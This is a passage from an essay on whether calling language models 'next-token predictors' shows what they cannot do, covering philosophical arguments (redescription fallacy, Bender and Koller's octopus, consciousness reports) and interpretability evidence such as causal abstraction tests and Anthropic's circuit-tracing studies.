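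One method copied lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain area does from the abilities that are lost when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. A little under half of the transistors made no difference when disabled, and about as many were needed for all three games. Some of the others were needed for only one game. These transistors carried out simple operations, such as adding, that weren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

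Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists compare a neuron's activity with what an animal sees. Some transistors' activity was strongly related to brightness, though none of them served to represent it. Other methods found real structure. Breaking down the whole chip's activity into a few components, for example, revealed the clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But the methods missed the organisation a textbook would describe, in which registers hold values, a separate unit does arithmetic, and the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

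Keller and Eisenmann stress that researchers have perfect access to the activity of every artificial neuron in a language model, whereas a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of cells. But Jonas and Kording also had perfect access to the microprocessor they studied. Early results on single neurons in language models were also mixed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

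A microprocessor is an unusual test case for the study's methods, though, because it has few redundant parts and its engineers designed it to run any program. Methods that fail on it might do better on a network that has learned from data. Researchers on language models have also turned from single neurons to patterns of activity across many neurons, and they can change those patterns to test their effects.

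### Tokens, numbers and genes

Grzankowski and colleagues raise a problem for anyone who wants to describe a model in simpler terms. If an adviser is "really" just a next-token predictor, then by the same reasoning a next-token predictor should be just a "number cruncher", because below the tokens there is only linear algebra on lists of numbers. They believe that nobody is tempted to go this far, but some people are. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten complains about people who say that AI can't really think because "it's just maths".

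Anyone who describes a large language model as a token predictor needs a reason for choosing that level. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "number cruncher" leaves out what the numbers are for, because training adjusts them according to how well the system predicts tokens. They then argue that later training calls for a still higher-level description, because it gives the system new functions such as answering questions.

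A defender of the token description can reply that stopping at tokens is not arbitrary, because the model outputs probabilities over tokens and pretraining scores it on them. A chatbot still outputs token probabilities after later training. This is a good reason to mention tokens, but it doesn't justify saying that a model "just" predicts them. Anyone who gives this reason has already accepted that a true description of the system, such as one in terms of numbers, can leave out something important.

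Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the token description with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made popular a decade later. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. The philosopher David Hull responded by distinguishing replicators from interactors. Replicators, such as genes, pass on copies of themselves. Interactors, such as organisms, interact directly with their environment, and their success or failure decides which replicators spread. Biologists need both concepts to explain "selfish" genetic elements, which make extra copies of themselves and can damage the genome that carries them. Selection favours such an element at the level of the gene but works against it at the level of the genome.

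In the comparison, tokens are the units that make up the model's text, and sentences and paragraphs are the larger units that serve a purpose for a reader. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that both kinds of reductionist mistakenly think explaining how something is built explains everything about it.

They support the comparison with a formal link. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the learner picks a response at random and, if it succeeds, becomes more likely to pick it again. If we treat the probabilities as shares of a population, successful responses spread as fitter organisms do. The formula for reweighting replies in training on human preferences has the same form as a simple model of evolution. In that model, a type's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. If three types make up 70, 20 and 10 per cent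 of a population, and the second leaves 7.39 times as many offspring as each of the others, their shares become 31, 65 and 4 per cent, the same as those of the three replies in the earlier example.

In that kind of training, a whole reply succeeds or fails, so the comparison fits well. It fits pretraining less well, because pretraining scores single tokens and adjusts the weights directly instead of trying out responses and keeping the successful ones.

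The analogy is weakest in matching tokens to genes, because a gene leaves copies that undergo further selection and a token in a reply does not. The token is therefore a building block but not a replicator. Defenders of the gene's-eye view could add that Dawkins distinguished replicators from the "vehicles" that carry them. Someone who favours the token description can likewise agree that sentences matter.

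Grzankowski and colleagues are also vague about what the model has learned beyond single tokens. They call it an association network among tokens, and treat attention's use of many earlier tokens at once as a sign of it. A critic who calls models stochastic parrots could accept all of that, because it shows that a prediction can depend on many words, but not that the network represents the structure of a sentence, let alone its meaning.

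### Natural selection and the predicting brain

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also accuses critics of confusing levels, but he means levels of optimisation. Each of these levels is a process that shapes the next, whereas Marr's levels are descriptions of one system at one time. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to store the vocabulary of a native language or the face of a particular mother, so it builds a brain that can learn them. Similarly, AI companies choose a training method, and training shapes the network's internal procedure.

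Alexander argues that what a process selects for need not appear in what it produces. Natural selection shaped the human brain, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander's example from AI is deciding where to end a line of text, a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, though the training objective specifies neither the curves nor the rotation.

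*Against LLM Reductionism* made a similar comparison earlier, and proposed calling language models "next-token-prediction artefacts" rather than predictors. It suggests that the difference would show on text unlike the training data, where a network's habits might no longer help it predict the next token. Similarly, people's drives helped their ancestors to reproduce, but often don't lead to reproduction now that contraception is available.

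The post then describes a hypothetical form of natural selection that acts directly on next-word prediction. A hundred thousand chimpanzees grow up in isolation and must complete texts from the web. The best 1 per cent reproduce, and this continues for a trillion years. Early winners just choose "the" a lot. Later ones complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the end they may have abilities indistinguishable from knowledge and inference. The author calls the story very speculative. It also depends on chimpanzees being able to acquire knowledge through mutations.

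Alexander concedes that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off". Evolution acts on genomes, and a brain's details are filled in by learning over a lifetime, whereas training sets a network's weights directly. The training objective therefore shapes what a network computes more directly than natural selection shapes what a person thinks.

For this reason he thinks token prediction should be compared with predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by predicting their sensory input, which he calls a "very close (not exact) analogue". In both, prediction errors drive learning, and the right answers come from the data rather than from a teacher. But in Rao and Ballard's influential 1999 model of vision, each brain area predicts the activity of the area below it and receives the errors in return, so prediction is part of how the brain processes a scene from moment to moment. A standard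 language model predicts tokens only at its output and compares them with real text only during training. When it writes a reply, it has no correct next token to match. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain works by predictive coding.

Predicting sensations and predicting text also reward different knowledge. A person who meets a tiger, to use Alexander's example, does better by predicting how it will pounce, while a language model does better by predicting what people write about tigers. The low human scores in the guessing game that Shlegeris and colleagues ran count against treating the two kinds of prediction as nearly the same task, but not against predictive coding, which concerns sensations.

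So Alexander's claim that people are predictors on every level where AI is one depends on a disputed theory and a loose match. His claim that an objective differs from the thinking it produces doesn't depend on either, because natural selection provides an example. Keller and Eisenmann use the same example to argue that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing. They note that the pressure to survive and reproduce led animals to develop goals as elaborate as defending territory and forming social bonds.

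Natural selection produced human thought, but it also produced bacteria and oak trees. Its example shows that a simple objective *can* lead to complex thought, and gives no reason to believe that one has done so in a particular system. Alexander goes further when he writes that the structures inside both humans and AIs "look like good, normal thinking", which no comparison with evolution or the brain could establish about a language model.

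## Does "it only predicts tokens" show what a model cannot do?

People who infer limits from the token description seldom write the inference out. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. This fully explains the text it produces.
3. If we can fully explain what a system produces without mentioning reasoning or understanding, the system needs neither.
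4. So the model does not reason or understand.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A tourist who orders dinner by pointing at the menu may still speak French. At most, the premises would show that a model's output is no evidence of reasoning. That would still be a serious result, because output is most of the evidence people have.

The first premise is true as a claim about a standard chatbot's output format. But the conclusion depends on a claim about the model's internal procedure, which is the point in dispute. The word "only" makes it easy to confuse the two claims.

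The claim that prediction fully explains the text is also doubtful, because a model that continued "Nine plus nine makes" with a word other than "eighteen" would be a next-token predictor too. A list of every weight and every multiplication would be a full explanation, but it would include any procedure the network has for drawing conclusions from premises, even if it didn't label that procedure as reasoning.

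### The redescription fallacy

The remaining premise is that a full explanation in simple terms leaves no need to appeal to reasoning. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the mistake behind this premise the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that a system cannot have some mental capacity merely because its operations can also be described in simpler, non-mental terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because its activity is a collection of neurons firing. For Millière and Buckner, the question is whether the simple operations, suitably organised, carry out the same processes as a mind.

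They allow that such an argument can succeed if it comes with evidence that a system of the kind described is incapable of the task. Early statistical language models provide an example. Take a program that predicts each word from the previous word alone, and give it two texts:

- All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is
- All men are Greek, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is

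Both kinds of text end in "is", so a program that predicts the next word from the previous word alone has to return the same probabilities for both. If the two kinds are equally common, it does best by giving "mortal" and "Greek" a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 0.69. A program that used the premises could reduce the loss to zero. More training text would not help the first program, so here we can infer what a program cannot do from a simple description of it. But the inference depends on the words "from the previous word alone", because "it predicts the next word" is also true of the program that uses the premises.

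This proof doesn't apply to a transformer, which can use the whole context, but that doesn't show that a transformer reasons. Millière and Buckner suggest starting by assuming that a language model is a "Blockhead", after a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. That machine's programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything a judge might type, and it only looks the replies up. Most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however well it conversed.

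The assumption is a reasonable starting point. Neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random, where there is no rule to learn. A model trained on much of the internet may likewise have had the question in its training data. Psychologists who study animals follow a similar custom, Morgan's Canon, of preferring the simplest explanation of a behaviour until the evidence rules it out. Millière and Buckner think the evidence rules out the view that language models are mere Blockheads. Their criticism still leaves the deflationist's suspicion as a hypothesis to test, but facts about the training objective often cannot settle it.

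### When predicting a token takes reasoning

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, divide arguments like the four-step one into two groups. According to superfluity arguments, we can explain the model's behaviour without attributing a mental ability to it. According to exclusion arguments, something about the model's history or workings rules the ability out. Either kind can be based on how the model was trained or on how it works.

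| Appeal to | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training text contains reports of experiences, so a model can produce such reports without having any | The model never learned language by working out what speakers intend, so it cannot understand |
| Workings | Token prediction accounts for what look like assertions, so there is no need to suppose beliefs | Matrix multiplication happens without a body, and only something with a body can feel pain |

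A superfluity argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. The deflationary explanation must also be the better one.

It is hard to show that a low-level explanation rules out a higher-level one. We can explain why a woman took an umbrella by saying that she expected rain or by describing events in her nervous system, and most people accept both explanations. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning must accept the same argument about neurons or explain how the two cases differ. Some philosophers do hold that physical causes leave nothing for mental causes to explain. But if they are right, the argument applies to people too, so it gives no special reason to doubt that language models reason.

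Predicting a token can itself be a reasoning task, so describing a model as a token predictor may not rule out reasoning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that "next-token prediction on broad data" is a general name for many different tasks. For example, completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one.

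A model could have memorised the line about Socrates, which is probably the best-known example in logic. But with 1,000 names, 1,000 kinds of thing and 1,000 properties, there are a billion arguments of this form to memorise. A shortcut would need less memory, such as copying the word that follows "are". This gives the right answer for "All squirgles are splonky, Gilfred is a squirgle, therefore Gilfred is", but the wrong one if the sentence begins "No squirgles are splonky", where the next word should be "not". Each shortcut fails on some texts and so raises the loss on them, while a system that followed the rules of inference would get them all right.

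This is a reason to expect that training sometimes rewards reasoning, but it doesn't show that a given network has learned to reason. If the texts on which a shortcut fails are rare, training may leave the shortcut in place. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn logic from its examples, but they claim that nothing about the objective prevents it from learning logic.

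*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a bolder claim with the example of a student interviewing a physics professor. The professor thinks in silence and then gives an answer nobody has given before. According to the page, a system that could predict that answer from the question would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. Lucky guesses aside, this seems right, because the system could not have memorised an answer that did not yet exist. But the conclusion holds only for a system that predicts such answers, and a model can have a low average loss on internet text without doing so, because many tokens in ordinary prose are easier to predict.

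### Is the simpler explanation better?

Deflationists often appeal to parsimony, the principle that an explanation shouldn't assume more than it needs. If training on text already accounts for a model's answers, then assuming it can also reason seems unnecessary.

We have reason to prefer the simpler of two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare two explanations of a model's correct answers on the Sally-Anne task, a test for children in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. One explanation is that the model can keep track of what other people believe. If so, it should also pass other tests of the same ability, and failures would count against the explanation. The other explanation, that the model predicts tokens, would fit a pass or a failure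 on any of these tests, just as "matter in motion" would fit anything a person does.

A deflationist might answer that the token explanation does predict that the model will fail when the details of the story change. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a general ability to track beliefs, so it cannot favour either.

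Their reply is convincing, but they go too far when they write that explanations of this kind predict nothing about behaviour. Ku and colleagues used the training objective to predict some of the errors models make. Still, predicting that a model will often make certain errors is much weaker than predicting that it lacks an ability.

Deflationists have a better argument when they name a particular shortcut, such as copying the word after "are". That explanation does compete with reasoning. It is simpler, and anyone can test it with a sentence that begins with "No". The appeal to parsimony therefore has force for a specific shortcut but very little for token prediction in general.

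### Shanahan's engineering fact

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a more careful deflationary account than the four-step argument. Shanahan writes that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are most likely to follow, given the distribution of words in public text. The model's task is the same for "Twinkle twinkle" and for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring, even though people can tell a fact from a nursery rhyme or a novel.

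Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He points out that a person can know that "little" follows "twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

He does not extend this argument to reasoning, which he finds "harder to settle". The rules of logic hold whatever the premises are about, as in his line about Gilfred the squirgle, so a system with no access to the world could still reason correctly. He calls next-token prediction an engineering fact in this context, and notes that it is enough to solve unseen problems.

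He thinks the model can plausibly acquire a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns, and he rejects the idea that it pastes together fragments of its training text. For example, given a list in which "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" leads to "spluffy", a model can continue "crick, crack" with "cruck".

If prediction is enough to solve unseen problems, being a predictor doesn't prevent a model from solving them. For a sentence that nobody has written, there are no counts of what came next, so the model's prediction depends on how it extends the patterns it has learned. If it extends them in accordance with the rules of logic, "reasoning" is a natural name for what it does, despite the deflationist objection that talk of reasoning is pointless if prediction is enough. Whether the model extends patterns this way is a question about its internal procedure.

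Shanahan's warning about trust is more convincing. A theorem prover is a program that applies the rules of logic at each step, so its conclusions follow from its premises. A language model may produce a valid argument by completing a pattern, but completing a pattern can also lead from true premises to a false conclusion. He argues that we could fully trust a model's unaided arguments only after finding a mechanism inside it that follows the rules of logic faithfully. That is a good reason to check a model's proofs, but not to think it cannot produce them, since people also reason without such a guarantee.

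In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he meant to reduce LLMs to next-token predictors. He writes that his earlier uses of "just" and "really" were never meant as claims about the ultimate nature of these systems. He had also written that many tasks requiring intelligence in people "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and now thinks "cast as" would have been better.

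Shanahan also separates the "bare-bones" model, a function that returns probabilities and does nothing by itself, from a chatbot or agent built around it. *Talking About Large Language Models* describes the function, and what is true of the function may not be true of the larger system. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which Shanahan co-wrote, calls current models "surely more than" stochastic parrots. Some critics have also begun to treat the larger systems differently. The newsletter post *on flocks* stops describing agents such as Claude Code as parrots and prefers the term "stochastic flocks".

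### The octopus and the missing meanings

Exclusion arguments don't need a better explanation of a model's behaviour. If the history of a system rules out understanding, then its answers are no evidence of understanding, however good they are. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the most influential argument of this kind. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to achieve. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, "sequentially or not". Their argument is about what the training data lack. It doesn't depend on the model predicting the *next* token, so it also covers diffusion models such as LLaDA.

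In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. A accepts the reply, but she supplies all the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what "stick" or "bear" refers to and has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, it produced "You're not going to get away with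 this!"

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about performance, and the prediction now looks wrong. The octopus has read only two people's messages, while a current model was trained on many accounts of bears, sticks and improvised weapons and can give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep finding new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also answer new messages by extending a pattern, as in Shanahan's "cruck" example, without storing a reply for each one.

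Their claim about meaning is harder to refute with examples of performance. They acknowledge that accurate translation by systems that learn from separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. Anyone can make the same reply about legal advice or physics, but each such reply removes another limit on what a model can do. Eventually, "it doesn't understand" becomes a label for the system that no longer helps us predict which tasks it will fail.

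Part of the argument still holds. Words alone do not connect "coconut" to coconuts, and a system with only text could not point to one on a beach unless something else supplied the connection. This limit applies to fewer and fewer systems, because many current models also train on images. Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't cover models that learn from more than form, and they give photographs as an example.

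Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub and must work out what a program will do when it runs. They call the test "patently unfair" because the code doesn't show its own results. But they concede that the code includes tests pairing inputs with outputs, from which a suitably equipped system might learn what Java programs do. Reinforcement learning on checkable results gives a model this kind of information directly, because a program runs the model's code and reports whether it works. A chatbot trained this way is therefore not a language model in their sense.

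Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a similar exclusion argument in the parrots paper, on the ground that "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what writers and readers have in mind because doing so helps it to predict text. They find this especially plausible after training on human preferences, where the reward depends on what people want. This is only a possibility, since a general habit of politeness would also raise the reward without any attention to a particular reader. But it is enough to block an argument that training *rules out* such representations. The argument that a chatbot cannot feel pain because it has no body is open to a different objection, since cognitive scientists still disagree about whether feeling requires a body.

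In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna still take a deflationary view, calling chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Like "next-token predictor", this label describes how the text is produced, and we need a further argument to conclude anything about how good the text can be. In her 2026 post *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender responds to the claim that she calls models "just" stochastic parrots. She points out that "just" implies a scale, as in "she is just 5 feet tall", so people who attribute that claim to her also attribute a ranking to her, perhaps of functionality. If she intends no such ranking, then "stochastic parrot" concerns meaning, and people who use it to predict what models will fail to do are drawing their own conclusion.

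### Reports of conscious experience

The deflationary argument has real force on one subject, consciousness. Many chatbots will discuss their own supposed consciousness, and some of what they write reads like a report of feelings. Their training text contains an enormous number of such reports by people. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reject most superfluity arguments but accept that the one about consciousness may succeed. Training on human reports of experience plausibly fully explains why a model produces them, and this explanation competes with the suggestion that the model writes them because it is conscious.

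A little probability theory shows why this case differs from the one about Socrates. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis false)

Suppose a conscious model would write "I feel sad" in some conversation with probability 0.9. A model without consciousness that had learned from the same text would write it about as often, because people in the text write it in similar conversations. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1, so seeing the sentence leaves the odds that the model is conscious almost unchanged. Now suppose a model solves a new logic puzzle that a system able to reason would solve with probability 0.9, and a system relying on memory and shortcuts would solve with probability 0.1. The ratio is 9, so even odds that the model can reason become 9 to 1.

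The numbers are invented, but the difference between the ratios is real, because the training text contains the sentences a conscious speaker would use but not the answer to a puzzle that nobody has posed before. If the puzzle was in the training text, the second ratio also falls towards 1. An output is evidence of an ability only if a system without that ability would have been less likely to produce it, and this is true whether or not the output consists of tokens.

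A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a model's reports are poor evidence that it is conscious but no evidence that it isn't. If developers trained a model to deny having feelings, the denials would be equally uninformative. People also learn to talk about pain from others, but we have more evidence about them than their words, including bodies and behaviour like our own.

### Play-Doh, WD-40 and the purpose of a model

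Some critics of the deflationary view argue that post-training has made models into something other than predictors. In the paper with the baseball and baking models, Grzankowski and colleagues start from the idea that a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and add that functions can change. Play-Doh, for example, began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer began selling it as one, adding colours and moulds.

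WD-40, by contrast, is a spray for driving water out of machine parts, and the letters stand for "water displacement". Many people use it as a lubricant, but the basic product has stayed largely the same, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still "just a water displacer". They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers optimise them after pretraining to answer questions or give advice.

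*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* uses a dirty joke to illustrate the change. A model may have learned that the most likely last word of the joke is a swear word. If later training has discouraged swearing, the model will often steer towards a different punchline, even after it has begun telling the joke. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that such output is no longer pure prediction.

Shanahan had already given a deflationary answer to this argument in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half despises. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. After training on the preferences of raters who favour neutrality, it might write "well-known politician". Shanahan thinks this training changes the task only slightly. The model still predicts which words are likely to come next,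 but they must now be words that raters would approve of. He still considers the result a model of human language, though a "slightly skewed" one.

This answer fits the reweighting formula for training on human preferences, though "slightly" understates the possible change, since the formula can make a one-in-a-million reply the most likely one. The answer is also consistent with the argument about Play-Doh, because a chatbot can acquire a new function and still return probabilities for the next token, just as the toy is still made of dough.

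When a system's function changes, so does the standard we judge it by. When GPT-2 produced text about a fictional president who resigned under fire, that may have been a reasonable prediction of how such a passage would continue. The same reply is a mistake in a chatbot optimised by its developers to answer questions. This difference affects what users may expect and what they can blame a developer for.

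A system's function doesn't determine what it can do, however. A smoke alarm with a dead battery still has the function of detecting smoke, and a chatbot tuned to write medical reports may write bad ones. In Shanahan's thought experiment, developers with an astronomical number of raters and enough time start from a network that produces random tokens and reward any sensible output until the network writes as well as a conventionally trained model. The two models would have comparable abilities despite their opposite histories. He concludes that the nature of the finished model matters more than how it was made. This counts against exclusion arguments as much as against the argument from function, since both rely on a model's history.

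Grzankowski and colleagues' own example supports the same conclusion. They grant that WD-40 is good at lubricating, even though they deny that it is a lubricant. Similarly, developers optimise a base model only to predict text, but a good one can still answer questions.

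## What a higher-level description must show to count as an explanation

The failure of the argument from token prediction doesn't make any richer description of a model true. Someone who claims that a model reasons, or counts, or adds two numbers before a third is making a claim about its internal procedure, and that claim needs evidence of its own. From weakest to strongest, the evidence can be that:

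- the description fits what the model has done so far
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property off the network's internal activity, finds the quantity that the description mentions
- an intervention, which changes that activity, alters the output as the description predicts
- the quantity screens off lower-level detail, so that someone who knows its value can ignore the activity underneath

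### Testing a network that adds

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three digits. A person would probably add the first two and then the third, (a + b) + c. Suppose the network gives the right answer for all 1,000 combinations of three digits. Its behaviour then fits (a + b) + c, a + (b + c) and a stored table of 1,000 answers equally well.

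On one test of three-digit addition, a language model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Many researchers call such jumps "emergent". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a jump in scores isn't enough to justify the word, and that researchers should also have to find new, simplified representations inside the network that account for its success.

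A probe can find a quantity inside a network that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues constructed an example with three internal units. One holds a + b, another holds a + b + c, and the last holds c. The output copies the unit with the full total and does not depend on the other two. A probe can read a + b from the first unit without error, but the network does not produce its output by adding a and b, then adding c.

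An intervention can show whether a network computes its answer as (a + b) + c. Suppose we give the network 2, 3 and 4, and it answers 9. We then give it 1, 1 and 7 and record the activity at the place that supposedly holds a + b, which should now stand for 2. Finally, we run 2, 3 and 4 again but insert the recorded activity at that place. A network that uses (a + b) + c must now answer 2 + 4 = 6, even though the right answer to both problems is 9. A network that computes a + b but doesn't use it still answers 9. If a network adds b and c first, replacing that sum with the one recorded from the second problem gives 2 + 8 = 10.

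Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The description passes if, for every pair of inputs,

answer to (a, b, c) with the sum inserted from (a′, b′, c′) = (a′ + b′) + c

For single digits, there are a million such pairs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a corresponding test succeeds for the place that carries c, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In general, a simpler algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network can be mapped to it so that interventions on the two have matching effects.

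One successful swap would show only that the chosen place influences the answer. Testing every pair also checks whether the sum screens off the digits it came from. Krakauer and colleagues treat screening off as a minimum requirement for emergence: the higher-level description must let us ignore microscopic details when we predict what the system will do. In the notation of probability, with c held fixed,

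P(answer | sum, digits behind the sum) = P(answer | sum)

Suppose we describe part of a network as storing the sum of two digits. Both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 make 5, so if only the sum matters, replacing that part's activity in a run on 2 and 3 with its activity from a run on 1 and 4 should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, later parts of the network use something about the separate digits, and our description leaves out a detail that we need.

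Trained networks seldom pass perfectly, so researchers report the share of pairs of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share, called interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how well the algorithm approximates the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Each hypothesis was that, by a given layer, the network had added none of the numbers, a particular two of them, or all three. These hypotheses were only partly faithful to the network, even on this simple task.

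Geiger and colleagues also tested networks on a language task: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". After training on the task, BERT, a Google model that learned language by filling in missing words, was right 88 per cent of the time, and a simpler network was right 46 per cent of the time. Interventions showed that BERT partly followed a step-by-step logical algorithm but revealed no such structure in the simpler network, so the method can give a negative result. However, the researchers had also trained both networks on the correct answers for parts of sentences, and without those answers BERT's accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can follow such an algorithm than that it will learn one without this extra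 training.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers work at Anthropic and had full access to the network. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have stored an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first arrive at Texas and then at its capital.

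To avoid relying on single neurons, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others and sorted related features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it on that model.

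Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce words that weren't capitals. Suppressing the "Texas" features and switching on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento".

The two-step description predicts Sacramento, whereas "it predicts the next token" fits Austin just as well. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the description to fit the result.

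The two-step description does less well on screening off, because the diagram also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". The state of the "Texas" features therefore doesn't capture everything about Dallas that affects the answer. For this prompt, the memorised-shortcut and two-step explanations are both partly right. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

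The strength of an intervention also affects what it shows. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), who discuss the experiment in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a feature counts as a representation only if it has a causal role like this and doesn't merely accompany mentions of its subject. But no ordinary text produces a feature at ten times its maximum, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it normally does. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it inserts only activity that the network produces on a real input. The Texas experiment lies in between, because the "California" features came from a real prompt,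 but the researchers set their strength and needed larger boosts for some places that aren't American states.

The study has other limits. The researchers estimate that their tracing method gives "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why information moved from one position to another.

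The figure of a quarter describes the method and doesn't measure how often the model uses intermediate steps. On the other prompts, the method may have missed such steps, or there may be none.

Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Krakauer and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that language models are intelligent. They think intelligence means doing more with less, as when physicists apply one inverse-square law to gravity, light and sound, and they compare the workings of language models to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way. In their view, language models have at best emergent capabilities, comparable to a calculator's engineered ones, and emergent intelligence remains unproven. Their objection concerns the model as a whole. The swap from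 Texas to California still supports a compact description of a single step, but a list of such steps would not be a compact description of the model.

### Counting characters to predict a line break

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the same model decides where to end a line of text, the example that Alexander used. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings, the model has to predict when the next token will be a line break. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line must break before it. But the network receives only the tokens' ID numbers, which don't indicate how many letters each token has.

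The researchers found that the network solves the problem in stages:

1. Its first layers combine the lengths of the tokens into a running count of characters. Each count corresponds to a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions. The line width has a similar curve.
2. Parts of the attention mechanism rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full.
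3. Later layers place the remaining space and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't.
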